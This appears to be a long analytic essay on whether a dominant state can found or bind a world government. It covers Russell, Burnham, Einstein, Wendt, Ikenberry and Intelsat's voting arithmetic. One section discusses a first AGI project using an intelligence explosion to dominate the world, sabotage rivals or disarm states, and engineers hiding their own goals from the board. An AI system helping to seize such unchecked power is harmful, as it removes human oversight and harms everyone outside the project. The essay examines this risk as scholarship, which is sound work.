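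China won concessions from the United States in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers needed and could not quickly buy elsewhere. In October the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend new export controls, and China suspended its latest restrictions for a year. Even the strongest state is therefore vulnerable where it depends on one dominant supplier. But China was pursuing its own interests, and an international body would have to persuade such a supplier to use its position on behalf of everyone else.

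The strongest member can also put financial pressure on the body. *The United Nations in the Twenty-First Century* describes how conservatives in the US Congress refused to pay American dues in full or on time. In 1999 Congress agreed to pay much of the debt on conditions that included a smaller American share of the budget, and the other members accepted a cut from 25% to 22% the following year. The other members could have taken away the American vote in the General Assembly once the debt exceeded two years' dues, but their financial loss would have far outweighed the United States' loss of influence.

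In 1946 the Atomic Development Authority might have had more power over the United States than its voting rules suggest. Most of the uranium for the first American bombs had come from the Belgian Congo, and an authority that controlled the world's mines could have stopped the supply. The United States would have kept the bombs it had already made. Belgium had also promised its uranium to the Americans and the British in 1944, so the Authority could have used this power only if Belgium had been willing to break an agreement with its most powerful ally.

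## World government through one state's lead

A world authority founded by agreement needs the consent of the strongest state. A state with a large enough lead over the rest could found the authority itself and make the others join. Several writers proposed this between 1945 and 1949, while only the United States had atomic bombs, and two researchers have recently made a related argument about AI. The founder would control such an authority at the start, so defenders of the idea have to explain why other states should expect that control to end.

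### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell went to prison in 1918 for writing against the First World War. In August 1945, before Japan surrendered, he wrote an article about the atomic bomb. According to an editors' note from McMaster University (2019), which keeps his papers, the article already argued for forcing a world government and predicted that the United States would not internationalise its atomic secrets. Five American periodicals refused the version of this argument that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed in October 1946, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121383*, an entry in the catalogue of his letters.

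Russell wanted the countries outside the Soviet bloc to form an alliance with overwhelming power. It would invite the Soviet Union to join and accept international control of atomic energy, and would go to war if the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union could have kept its socialist economy, because members would give up only their armaments and their right to make war. In 1945 he had set four conditions for such a war:

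- A state refuses to join and nobody can persuade it peacefully.
- The alliance can win without completely exhausting itself.
- The world government is democratic.
- The purpose is a system in which wars are less likely.

Critics often accused Russell of wanting to bomb Moscow without warning. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviewed his statements from those years and found no call for an unprovoked attack. Russell did change his mind about whether the threat of war would work.

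| Date | Proposal | Expected Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945, magazine article | War may be justified against a state that refuses to join | No forecast, though he was hopeful elsewhere |
| December 1947, speech in London | Join the alliance or face war | Probably agreement |
| March 1948, magazine article | The same threat | "No opinion" |
| May 1948, private letter | World government, by war if necessary | Refusal: "I do not think the Russians will yield without war" |
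| November 1948, talk at a London school | Strengthen the Western alliance, which must in time "impose itself upon the whole world" | Possibly gradual change, over about thirty years |

Bertrand Russell already had private doubts nine days before the London speech. On 24 November 1947, he wrote to Albert Einstein that the only hope of peace, a slender one, lay in frightening Russia. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 76414* adds that he had no "hope of reasonableness in the Soviet government".

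Newspapers reported Russell's school talk of November 1948 as a call for immediate war, which he denied. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1954 the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille published the letter Russell had sent him in May 1948. In a BBC interview in 1959 Russell said it was entirely true that he had advocated preventive war, and added, "I don't repent of it". He explained in his autobiography that he had thought the Soviet Union very likely to yield and had later forgotten proposing the threat. Perkins doubts that he forgot, because in 1951 Russell had publicly admitted that he once hoped to move the Russians by threats. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from the letter to Marseille, which recommended a threat that Russell expected to fail.

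Perkins sees an important moral difference between recommending a war and threatening one in the belief that the other side will give way. The difference matters in judging Russell, but it would have mattered less to the people of Moscow if the threat had failed. Russell himself told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

Russell's military assumptions were also doubtful. The United States had about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later, which would have done terrible damage but might not have defeated the Soviet army. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, although only the United States had the bomb. Nobody delivered Russell's ultimatum, so its effect remains unknown. But a government that took that risk over Berlin would probably not have given up its right to arm under threat.

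Nicolson, a British writer and former diplomat, heard the December speech. In *Marginal Comment* (1947), he noted that Russell first rejected compulsion because it would mean a third world war, but then proposed a federation of "good" nations that would compel the bad ones. Nicolson asked who would decide which nations were good, since there was no tribunal that all nations would accept. He also doubted that a peaceful country would be willing to use the bomb against countries that refused to obey.

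Russell's condition that the world government be democratic partly addresses the worry about control, since the Soviet Union would have had votes if it joined. But in the school talk he said that the Western alliance must remain uniquely powerful until the world had been "educated into a unified sanity". The alliance would presumably have judged when that had happened, so the strongest party would have decided when its own supremacy should end, as under Baruch's timetable.

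### Burnham's American empire

James Burnham, an American philosopher and former follower of Leon Trotsky, expected one state's supremacy to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the view that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he argued that atomic weapons would destroy civilisation if more than one power had them. A world government could hold a monopoly on these weapons, but he thought the world's peoples had too little in common to create such a government by consent, so a single state would have to impose it. In his view, only the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to do this, and Soviet rule would be totalitarian. He concluded that the United States had to act before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

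Burnham called the result an empire, even if it took the form of a federation. The United States would keep sole control of atomic weapons and have the deciding influence in world politics without needing to annex other countries, and its friends would keep their own governments. As a first step, he wanted the United States to form a union with Britain and its dominions, with common citizenship. He believed that the Third World War had started in April 1944 with a mutiny among Greek forces in Egypt.

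Burnham openly grants that the strongest state would run the world authority, and he defends this as the lesser evil. His defence depends on there having been no alternatives except Soviet rule and destruction. George Orwell, who reviewed the book that year, thought Burnham had overlooked other possibilities, such as a democratic socialist federation in Western Europe.

Burnham's prediction has not come true. Five states had atomic weapons by 1964, and neither a world empire nor an atomic war has followed. He could reply that the world has been lucky, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly supports this. But a risk that the world has survived for eighty years, even by luck, is a weaker reason for empire than the near-certain destruction he expected.

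The United States adopted something closer to a modest alternative that Russell had described in October 1945. Under that plan, the United States would keep the bomb for the time being and protect any country that joined its alliance and agreed not to make bombs. Perkins thinks the plan anticipated NATO, founded in 1949. The arrangement gave the United States hegemony over part of the world without an ultimatum, because the members wanted American protection.

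### Einstein and the Soviet scientists

Einstein also wanted a world government, but he hoped to found it with the Soviet Union. In a 1945 article, summarised in Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he proposed that the United States entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government. He suggested that the Soviet Union, as the power without the secret, write the first draft of that government's constitution.

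Two years later he set out his plan in an open letter, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947), reprinted in The Mahurangi Magazine. He wanted the General Assembly to have authority over the Security Council, to consist of delegates elected directly by voters, and to stay in session while it prepared a world government. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after sincere efforts to include it, the other countries should go ahead without it. Their "partial world government" should contain at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas, which would make it strong enough to give up military secrecy. It should admit Soviet observers, keep membership open on equal terms and never act as an alliance against outsiders.

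Four leading Soviet scientists, the physicists Sergei Vavilov and Abram Ioffe and the chemists Alexander Frumkin and Nikolai Semyonov, replied to Einstein in the Moscow magazine *New Times*. An American committee that he had helped to found later printed their letter and his answer as *Doctor Einstien's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (1948), with his name misspelt in the title.

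The four scientists wrote that the Soviet people had fought foreign armies after the revolution and again in the Second World War, and would not now hand over their independence. In their view, capitalist monopolies had outgrown their national markets and wanted the whole world open to them, and "world government" was an attractive label for the monopolies' supremacy. They thought popular elections would mean little in colonies and dependent countries. They objected most strongly to going ahead without the Soviet Union. They said this proposal differed little from the plans of open American imperialists, who wanted to replace the UN with a body they could control.

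Einstein agreed with part of this. He thought that a socialist economy had real advantages, that capitalism could not prevent unemployment, and that Russia's experience of invasion explained much of its suspicion. But he called the idea that the UN was an American puppet show a kind of mythology, and he was surprised that people so opposed to anarchy in the economy would defend it between states. He wrote that any government tends towards tyranny, but that civilised society cannot do without government (the passage is reproduced in WIST, a collection of quotations). He added that the danger was greatest where one government controlled the army, the schools, the press and everybody's livelihood, which plainly described the Soviet Union.

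Each side largely failed to answer the other's best point. The Soviet scientists blamed war on capitalism but did not say how sovereign states would avoid an atomic war while capitalism lasted. Einstein had already written in his open letter that the United States and Russia would be rivals even if both were communist. The 1969 border fighting between Soviet and Chinese troops supports his view.

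Einstein was too quick to dismiss the complaint about majorities. He granted in his letter that Russia might want guarantees against being in a "perennial minority as in the present Security Council". Putting the Assembly above the Council would have removed the Soviet veto, and the Assembly's vote on atomic control in 1948 showed how little support the Soviet Union had there. Direct elections might have helped in the long run. If seats had been allotted by population, the United States would have had about 6% of them and the Soviet Union slightly more. But the members of Einstein's government would first have had to agree to give India and China far more seats than the United States.

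A partial world government would have given the Soviet Union even more to fear. The United States then made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods, so in a body with two-thirds of world industry, American factories could have accounted for about three-quarters of the output. Einstein sincerely promised that this government would never act as an alliance against outsiders, but he offered no way to enforce the promise.

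Nobody can tell how freely the Soviet scientists wrote. Vavilov was president of the Academy of Sciences, and his brother Nikolai, a geneticist, had died in a Soviet prison in 1943. Whether the scientists' argument about majorities is right still depends on the votes and the distribution of industry, whatever their reasons for making it.

Einstein never accepted Russell's solution. In 1948 both men wrote to Marseille, whose paper "A Method to Enforce World Peace" proposed a world government. History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR* quotes Einstein's advice to show the Russians that aggression would gain them nothing and that joining had advantages, so that they would "take part without compulsion". Russell's letter forecast the opposite. In a letter dated 1 June 1948, now at Vassar College, Einstein wrote that he no longer thought Soviet fear of intervention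 was the main source of tension, because Washington had twice brusquely rejected direct talks. He worried that American policy might lead to a preventive war.

Einstein expected a world government to come even if the great powers fought again. In an Atlantic article quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he predicted that the victor would establish it. He thought such a government would depend on the victor's military power and could last only if the world remained militarised.

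### Wendt on conquest and recognition

Alexander Wendt, who considers a world state inevitable, disagrees with Einstein about what would happen after a conquest. In his account, people and states want recognition as equals with rights of their own, and they fight when others refuse it. As weapons become more destructive, refusal becomes more dangerous for both sides, so states gradually accept common restraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the process ends when all states expect to settle conflicts peacefully, protect one another against "crimes" and obey a common authority whose decisions are binding.

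Wendt accepts that one state might conquer the others before this process is complete. He thinks a world empire would be unstable, because the conquered would keep struggling for recognition. The empire would either break up, restarting the process, or accept its subjects as full members and so become a world state. On this view, it matters little in the end whether Washington, Moscow or an assembly founds the world government.

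Rome is a good example of what he has in mind. Its Italian allies supplied soldiers for its wars but lacked Roman citizenship, and in 91 BC many of them rebelled. Rome won the war largely by granting most of them citizenship. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire. Equal legal status gave the new citizens a kind of recognition, but Pettit would still call their position domination because they had no control over the emperor and nobody could dismiss him.

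Modern empires have more often broken up into separate states. India, Algeria and Indonesia won recognition by leaving empires, and the UN has grown from 51 members to 193. Wendt can treat these new states as a step towards a larger union, since only recognised states can join one as equals. But their history suggests that many peoples want recognition as separate states and may be satisfied once they have it.

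Another objection, made by the political scientist Vaughn Shannon in 2005, is that an inevitable outcome leaves people too little freedom to reject it, which fits badly with Wendt's general view that states make the international system through their own ideas and actions. Wendt replied that individuals may act freely while the system still tends towards one result, just as drivers choose their own routes but still cause a traffic jam on the only bridge. This shows that free choices can lead to a predictable result, but not that the international system has only one possible outcome. States with nuclear weapons have so far avoided major war with one another through deterrence, without a common government. Wendt must assume that deterrence will eventually fail or come to seem too risky. He sets no date by which this must happen, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against him.

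His argument would also be little comfort to people living under the empire. About three centuries passed between the defeat of Rome's Italian rebels and Caracalla's decree. A state deciding whether to resist an ultimatum would reasonably care more about those centuries than about what came after.

### The first AGI project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, considers what might happen after a company, a state or a group of states builds the first AGI. It revives the idea that a technical lead could produce a world government, though MacAskill and Hadshar regard this mainly as a danger to prepare for. Their argument has four steps.

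1. If developers can make AI systems pursue chosen goals, the first project must decide what those goals are. The obvious arrangement is to give its governing board the final word.
2. AGI might then take over AI research and improve itself so quickly that it soon becomes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This is an "intelligence explosion".
3. The project's lead would become so large that, unless others stopped it quickly, it could dominate the world. It might build a robot army, disarm other countries without bloodshed or sabotage rival projects.
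4. The board would then decide what happened next. It could share its power, but only if it chose to, so it would be a world government in fact if not in name.

MacAskill and Hadshar describe the note as work in progress in a line of research they do not plan to continue. They call the examples of what superintelligence could do speculative and list other outcomes, including one in which rivals soon catch up and not much happens. They claim only that they cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated explosion.

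They also think the outcome depends on who builds AGI. A company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state has far more force and could seize the company. Other countries could restrain a single state by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to restrain. An international project could therefore be more dangerous to outsiders than a national one, but safer for its members.

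### Whether the board would be in charge

A board has little control over an AI system if it cannot tell what goals the system has. A reader commenting on the forum copy of MacAskill and Hadshar's note *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) asks who would decide the AI's goal and how anyone would make sure that developers set that goal and not another. The engineers who train the system might add their own instructions, and board members without experts could not detect them. If the project ran in American buildings with mostly American staff, the United States might therefore control the system however the board voted. The Atomic Development Authority would have had the same problem in its early years.

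MacAskill and Hadshar hope that several governments on a board would watch one another. A footnote in the forum copy gives an example in which each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. That figure holds only if the leaders are independent of one another and all four must agree. A war scare could affect all four at once, and another commenter warns of such failures happening together. MacAskill's own design for a project would also give the United States a majority of the votes, so one leader could take any decision that needs only a simple majority, and the chance for those decisions would still be 20%.

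### How large the lead would be

A lead in AI can produce a world government only if the leader gains overwhelming power before anyone can copy its systems or attack it. Current leads are shorter than the American atomic monopoly, which lasted four years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said that month that Chinese models were a matter of months behind. American companies are usually closer to one another than that, and several have held the lead in turn.

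These measurements mostly compare released models. The real lead could be longer, since a company may use a much better model internally for months before releasing it, or shorter if a rival is also holding back a model. Test scores also provide little information about stolen models, which would let a follower catch up without repeating the research.

A short lead could still become a large one if AI speeds up research. If one project's systems make progress ten times faster, and its nearest rival reaches the same point seven months later, the leader will by then have made seventy months' worth of progress at the old pace, or nearly six years. If the systems only double the pace, the leader will have made fourteen months' worth. Estimating how large a lead could become therefore requires knowing not only the present gap in months but also roughly how much research would accelerate, and for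 how long.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also writing for Forethought, estimated that an explosion in software alone was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but only about 20% likely to compress more than ten. These percentages are rough because they rest on judgements about how quickly research gets harder and how far a shortage of computing power would slow it. They make a lead of several years' worth of progress plausible, though far from certain.

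### From a lead to a government

A lead in software would not immediately produce soldiers, factories or a defence against nuclear weapons. The project would need chips and electricity to run its systems, and time to build machines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the printing machines needed for the most advanced chips. Nine states have nuclear weapons, including some on submarines that are hard to find. A superintelligent system might eventually solve these problems, but the lead would have to last until it did. Rivals who expected to lose everything would have strong reasons to resort to sabotage or war before then.

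The United States from 1945 to 1949 is the nearest historical comparison. It had the only atomic bombs and the largest economy, yet it did not form a world government. It had few bombs, no wish to occupy the Soviet Union, and citizens who wanted their soldiers home. This suggests that a technical lead does not produce world rule by itself, but AI might remove some of the obstacles. Russell's alliance would have needed millions of people to fight and to govern the defeated. A project with obedient machines would need far fewer people, and the machines would not refuse orders or have to be brought home.

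The same difference weakens Wendt's reassurance about conquest. Rome admitted its Italian allies to citizenship partly because it needed their soldiers. An empire whose machines did the fighting and most of the work would depend much less on its subjects, so they would have less power to demand recognition. If the project's lead became large enough, its rule might therefore last longer than any earlier empire's.

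MacAskill and Hadshar want to prepare for this by putting a coalition of democracies in charge of the AGI project, under a temporary arrangement that members would renegotiate after some years. The American campaigner Clarence Streit had similar hopes in 1949, when his Atlantic Union Committee called for a federation of democracies that other countries could join as they became free. Soviet leaders saw the proposed federation as a way to strengthen the bloc against them. China would have the same reason to distrust a democratic AGI project, and a stronger reason if it expected the project to gain overwhelming power.

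The note gives two main reasons for leaving out non-democracies. The United States would be unlikely to accept a global democracy, because it would lose too much power. A worldwide electorate might also favour authoritarian rule. In a survey the note cites, 64% of people across 24 countries approved of having a strong leader or the army run their own country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The first reason leaves open whether other countries have cause to accept the arrangement. The second deserves more weight, but people's views on governing their own country are an uncertain guide to how they would vote on governing the world.

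MacAskill and Hadshar recommend offering the countries left out major benefits and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. In another note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill lists concentration of power among his main hesitations about an international project. The reassurances would be hardest to believe if the project could become strong enough to rule the world, which is the case for which he and Hadshar recommend them. Outsiders could not then punish the project for breaking its promise, and members could not force it to renegotiate once the temporary arrangement ran out. Any effective guarantee would have to be in place earlier, while other countries still had computer chips to withhold or weapons to defend themselves.

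## Whether a dominant state can bind itself

A dominant state can make its promises more credible by limiting its own power early, while other countries can still withhold something it wants. Political scientists call this binding. They disagree about whether it restrains a strong state or only puts in writing what that state was willing to do anyway. Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, is a good test because the United States held a majority of the votes and agreed to give it up.

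### Restraint in exchange for consent

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, describes the power that a state gains by winning a great war as a windfall. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them and go home, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order that they support. To build such an order, it has to overcome their fears of domination and abandonment, and Ikenberry's mechanism for doing this has four steps.

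1. The leading state offers to act through common institutions, whose rules limit how it can use its power.
2. The institutions give weaker states a regular say in its decisions, which Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities".
3. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to an order that suits the leading state.
4. Governments, armies and firms adapt to the rules, so leaving becomes costly and the order can survive when the leading state's advantage shrinks.

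Lake's bargain, in which the leading state provides order and other states obey, could work through that state's good conduct alone. Ikenberry, however, requires rules that reduce what the leading state can gain from its strength. He compares these rules to a constitution, which prevents a party that wins an election from cancelling the next one, so the losers can accept defeat without risking everything.

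Ikenberry expects binding to work best when the gap in power is large and the states are democracies. A large gap means the leading state can offer more, and it gives the other states more reason to fear it. Democracies make more credible promises, partly because they debate policy in the open. In 1950, for example, a Dutch diplomat could follow congressional hearings and lobby senators in Washington, but had no such opportunities in Moscow. Ikenberry thinks that a general security guarantee failed in 1815 mainly because the governments were not democratic and could not bind themselves. He blames the failure of 1919 more on President Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. The settlement after 1945 fits his theory best.

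He concedes that even then the United States tried to bind others while leaving itself as free as possible, for example through its veto at the IMF. He also acknowledges that if weaker states expect the leading state to decline, they might do better to wait and bargain later. He answers that waiting beside a very strong state is itself dangerous.

His main evidence is that NATO and the other Western institutions outlived the Soviet threat. He also thinks those institutions help explain why Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO, since the institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. But the Soviet Union was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany paid it billions of marks towards withdrawing its troops. Soviet leaders might have accepted much the same outcome even if they hadn't trusted Western institutions.

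### Rules that follow power

John Mearsheimer, an American realist, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions have almost no effect of their own. In his view, the strongest states create them to keep or increase their share of world power, and obey them when it suits. Institutions should therefore change soon after the balance of power does. Ikenberry cites Mearsheimer among the writers who expected the Western alliance to weaken after the Cold War. NATO expanded instead, which counts more against that forecast than against the general theory. American power also grew relative to everyone else's, and NATO may have lasted because the strongest state still wanted it.

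Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* praises Ikenberry's book but doubts its central idea of binding institutions. The doubt is reasonable, because a rule that a strong state obeys out of self-interest looks the same from outside as a rule that binds it. Telling them apart requires a case in which the strong state gave up something valuable that it could have kept, as the United States did on a small scale when President Bush withdrew its steel tariffs in 2003.

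In *Ruling the World*, Lloyd Gruber questions whether weaker states gain from international institutions. He argues that some members lose but stay because the winners have "go-it-alone power", meaning that the winners would continue to benefit if the losers left. Many political scientists assume instead that governments join institutions because membership makes them better off. One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. After Canada signed a free-trade agreement with the United States in 1988, Mexico risked losing investment to Canada. A Mexican government might have preferred that the two countries had no such agreement, but once they did, Mexico could be better off joining than staying out.

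Gruber's argument weakens consent as evidence. A government that joins voluntarily prefers joining to being left out, but it may have preferred the situation before the leading state acted.

### A bargain in numbers

An invented example shows what each theory claims. Suppose a leading state can gain 60 from a new technology on its own, and the other states together can gain 20 on their own. If they all cooperate, they gain 120 in total. The leading state will not accept less than 60, nor the others less than 20, so the leading state's share must be between 60 and 100.

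Now suppose that the leading state's outside option rises to 90, perhaps because its engineers no longer need foreign parts.

| Leading state's outside option | Gain from cooperation | Its possible share | The others' possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60 to 100 | 20 to 60 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 to 100 | 20 to 30 |

Cooperation is still worthwhile in the second case, but the other states have little left to bargain over. Voting rules would not help them much, because the leading state would refuse any rules likely to leave it with less than 90.

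Mearsheimer's objection concerns changes in the outside option after the states have signed. If the agreement gives the leading state 80 and it can now get 90 alone, it will leave unless it would lose more than 10 by doing so. To bind itself, the leading state must therefore accept an arrangement that would impose such losses if it left, such as shared ownership of equipment, dependence on foreign suppliers or a law that its own courts will enforce.

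Ikenberry argues that a leading state can increase the total gains from cooperation by restraining itself. Suppose the other states, fearing domination, hold back their best engineers, so that cooperation yields gains of only 100. The leading state could then get at most 80. If credible limits on its power persuaded the others to contribute fully, it could accept 85 out of 120 and still be better off.

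To illustrate Gruber's case, suppose the other states had 30 before the leading state began its project, and would have only 20 if they stayed out of it. They would accept an agreement that gave them 25, even though they had more before the project began.

### The votes of 1964

The United States had planned a global satellite system before it asked other countries how to run it. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. He also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT to build the system with foreign partners. COMSAT was a private company, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

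European governments considered threatening to set up a rival but realised they lacked the technology. They also had cable and radio networks to protect, and the American government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new cables where both were practicable. This fits Gruber's theory well, because the United States could go ahead alone and was making the Europeans' main alternative less attractive. But the Europeans also gained access to American inventions and a say in the new system, so it is hard to know whether they ended up worse off than before.

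HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the founders' quotas, which set each member's payments, ownership and votes.

| Member | Quota (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France and West Germany | 6.1 each |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan and Switzerland | 2.0 each |
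| Ten other European states | 5.7 in total |

At first the United States had 61 votes and the other members had 39 between them. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, although a meeting needed members with at least 8.5 further votes to be present. Fourteen kinds of decision, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches, needed the support of members whose combined votes exceeded those of the largest member by at least 12.5. These decisions therefore initially needed 73.5 votes, so the United States could veto them but needed other members' support to pass them.

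The numbers were carefully chosen. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, so the United States needed at least one European member to reach 12.5. The European states had 30.5 votes and could block an important decision if they voted together. But after sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 for decisions on the satellites for the first global system and on the budgets, contracts and launches for the early phases. The United States could then proceed with only Canada, Australia and Japan, which it had insisted on including in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

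Forethought gives the original American share of the votes as 60.1% and says that it could never fall below 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes, so the founders would keep at least 83% of their original shares. 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, which is less than a majority. The treaty's figure of 61.0% resolves the inconsistency, because 83% of it is 50.6%. Forethought probably swapped two digits by mistake.

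The United States could have vetoed important decisions even without this majority, because the other members needed 12.5 more votes than it had to overrule it, which was impossible while its share stayed above 43.75%. The majority mattered for ordinary decisions, such as whether to approve a particular country's ground station.

New members could even have helped the United States. If newcomers from outside Europe had taken the full 17%, the United States could have got its 12.5 extra votes from them, and the Europeans would have lost their power to block. As with the Soviet complaint about the UN Atomic Energy Commission, wider membership would have reduced American control only if the new members were willing to vote against the United States.

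COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system. HMSO's text made COMSAT responsible for preparing budgets, recommending the type of satellite, evaluating bids and signing contracts. The members' committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but it judged proposals that COMSAT had written. COMSAT had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the agreement existed. Members took most decisions unanimously, which may mean that COMSAT listened to them or that they saw little point in opposing it.

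### A temporary agreement

The arrangements of 1964 were explicitly temporary. The committee had to report on permanent ones by the beginning of 1969, and the United States then had to convene a conference. Such interim agreements help when two sides disagree about the future. The Europeans expected their technology to improve, so they wanted to bargain again later. The Americans wanted to make the early decisions themselves, particularly about the type of satellite, and were willing to give up later influence in exchange.

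A promise to renegotiate does little to bind a state that can stall the talks. The interim agreement was to remain in force until a permanent one replaced it, so failure at the conference would have left COMSAT in charge. The treaty's target date for new arrangements was 1 January 1970, but they took effect only in February 1973. According to Forethought, American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

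Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of the Intelsat talks, recalled them in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). He said that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" and that the main question was whether and how to make it international. Leonard Marks, the delegation's first chairman, had thought one meeting would be enough, but the talks lasted 27 months. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and the delegations settled the remaining disputes in May 1971.

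The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied votes to each member's use of the satellites. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally.

| | Interim agreement | Permanent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0% at the start | According to use, up to 40% |
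| Important decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| American veto | Yes | No, if all governors but three agree |
| Management | COMSAT | A director general, after a transition |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority. But on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could now pass a decision whatever their share of the votes, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking it. To pass its own proposals, it needed at least three other governors who together held about 27% of the votes, more than twice the share it had needed before.

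The permanent agreement also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. The assembly could approve amendments and had to confirm the director general, but it could only make recommendations on general policy. The board, where votes depended on use, controlled budgets and contracts.

COMSAT's management ended gradually. The company continued to run the satellites under contract until 1979, and the agreement required the director general to contract out technical work as far as practicable. COMSAT lost the right to manage the system, but its experience still made it the obvious contractor.

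### Why the United States gave ground

The United States had already obtained most of what it wanted by 1971. It had chosen satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which worked with simpler ground stations and so suited poorer countries. Intelsat had reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Later decisions mattered less to the United States, so it lost little by giving up some control over them.

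It also needed other countries' consent. Foreign governments controlled the ground stations on their territory, and an international body, with one vote per state, allocated radio frequencies. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended. Washburn thought COMSAT's managers realised that a single American company could not run such an organisation for ever. A refusal might have slowed Intelsat's growth and helped the Soviet Union, which proposed a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1968.

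The United States also gave up less by accepting the cap than it appeared to. Other countries were building ground stations, so the American share of use would have fallen anyway, and by the mid-1980s it was only about a quarter. In terms of the invented example, the American outside option was getting worse while everyone else's was improving. A government in that position may do well to accept a smaller share early, while others still value its agreement.

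These reasons support parts of all three theories. Ikenberry can point out that the United States kept its promise to negotiate, gave others a larger voice, and belonged to an organisation that had a near-monopoly for more than a decade. Mearsheimer can answer that the votes followed the expected shift in power. His theory explains the 40% cap well but the date less well. In 1971 the United States still had more than half of the ownership and the use, and it could have kept the interim agreement by letting the talks fail. The 1964 promise probably brought the change forward by several years, a modest effect.

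The United States was much less accommodating about rockets. Until the end of the 1970s, Western Europe had no reliable launcher of its own. In the early 1970s, the State Department proposed that any country planning a regional satellite system should have to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly that the system would not seriously harm Intelsat. The department recognised that this reading of the agreement would limit an earlier American commitment to launch European satellites. In 1974 the United States launched Symphonie, a French and West German satellite, on condition that the two countries did not use it commercially. Using its monopoly against others in this way gave them a strong reason to develop an alternative. The condition strengthened French support for a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979.

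The United States had accepted the weak rule on regional systems as a concession, but the rule later left it free to ignore any objection from the assembly. The United States had wanted a single global system, and compromised by letting the assembly make recommendations that nobody could enforce. In 1984 President Reagan approved competition with Intelsat by private American companies. Washburn pointed out the following year that the United States could go ahead even if the assembly objected, though it would be "thumbing its nose" at nearly every other country.

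### If the technology were military

Intelsat shared the less dangerous part of its technology. The rockets that launched its satellites were closely related to those that carried nuclear warheads, and the interim agreement exempted launch-related inventions from the duty to share. The armed forces built their own secret satellites, and American export controls made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain military research. The permanent agreement also barred Intelsat from offering specialised services for military use.

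A government would find similar concessions much harder to make over a weapon. When the United States accepted the 40% cap, it risked some revenue and prestige, and it could probably have built another satellite system within a few years if Intelsat had disappointed it. If it had given up a comparable share of control over atomic bombs, it could have lost a war through a mistake and might not have survived long enough to correct it. The Baruch Plan reflected this difference by having the United States give up its bombs last.

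NATO is a closer comparison. In 1966 the alliance created a Nuclear Planning Group, in which non-nuclear members discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. West Germany gained a voice in plans that could have destroyed much of its territory, but the American president kept the final decision on American weapons. Ikenberry describes this kind of arrangement, in which allies gain a voice but not command. It reassured the allies that the weapons were meant to protect, but it could offer a rival much less reassurance.

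It also matters whether the dominant state expects its lead to grow or shrink. American negotiators in 1964 expected their lead in satellites to shrink, so it made sense to trade later control for early control. A state that expects its lead to grow would be giving up the more valuable part. Forethought, which recommends Intelsat as a model for AGI, accepts that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance increases. Interim agreements would then let the leading state control the early decisions and negotiate from a stronger position when the parties met again. Other countries could protect themselves by reversing the usual default, so that the project had to stop if the parties did not reach a new agreement by a fixed date, but they would need some means of stopping it.

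### Leaving

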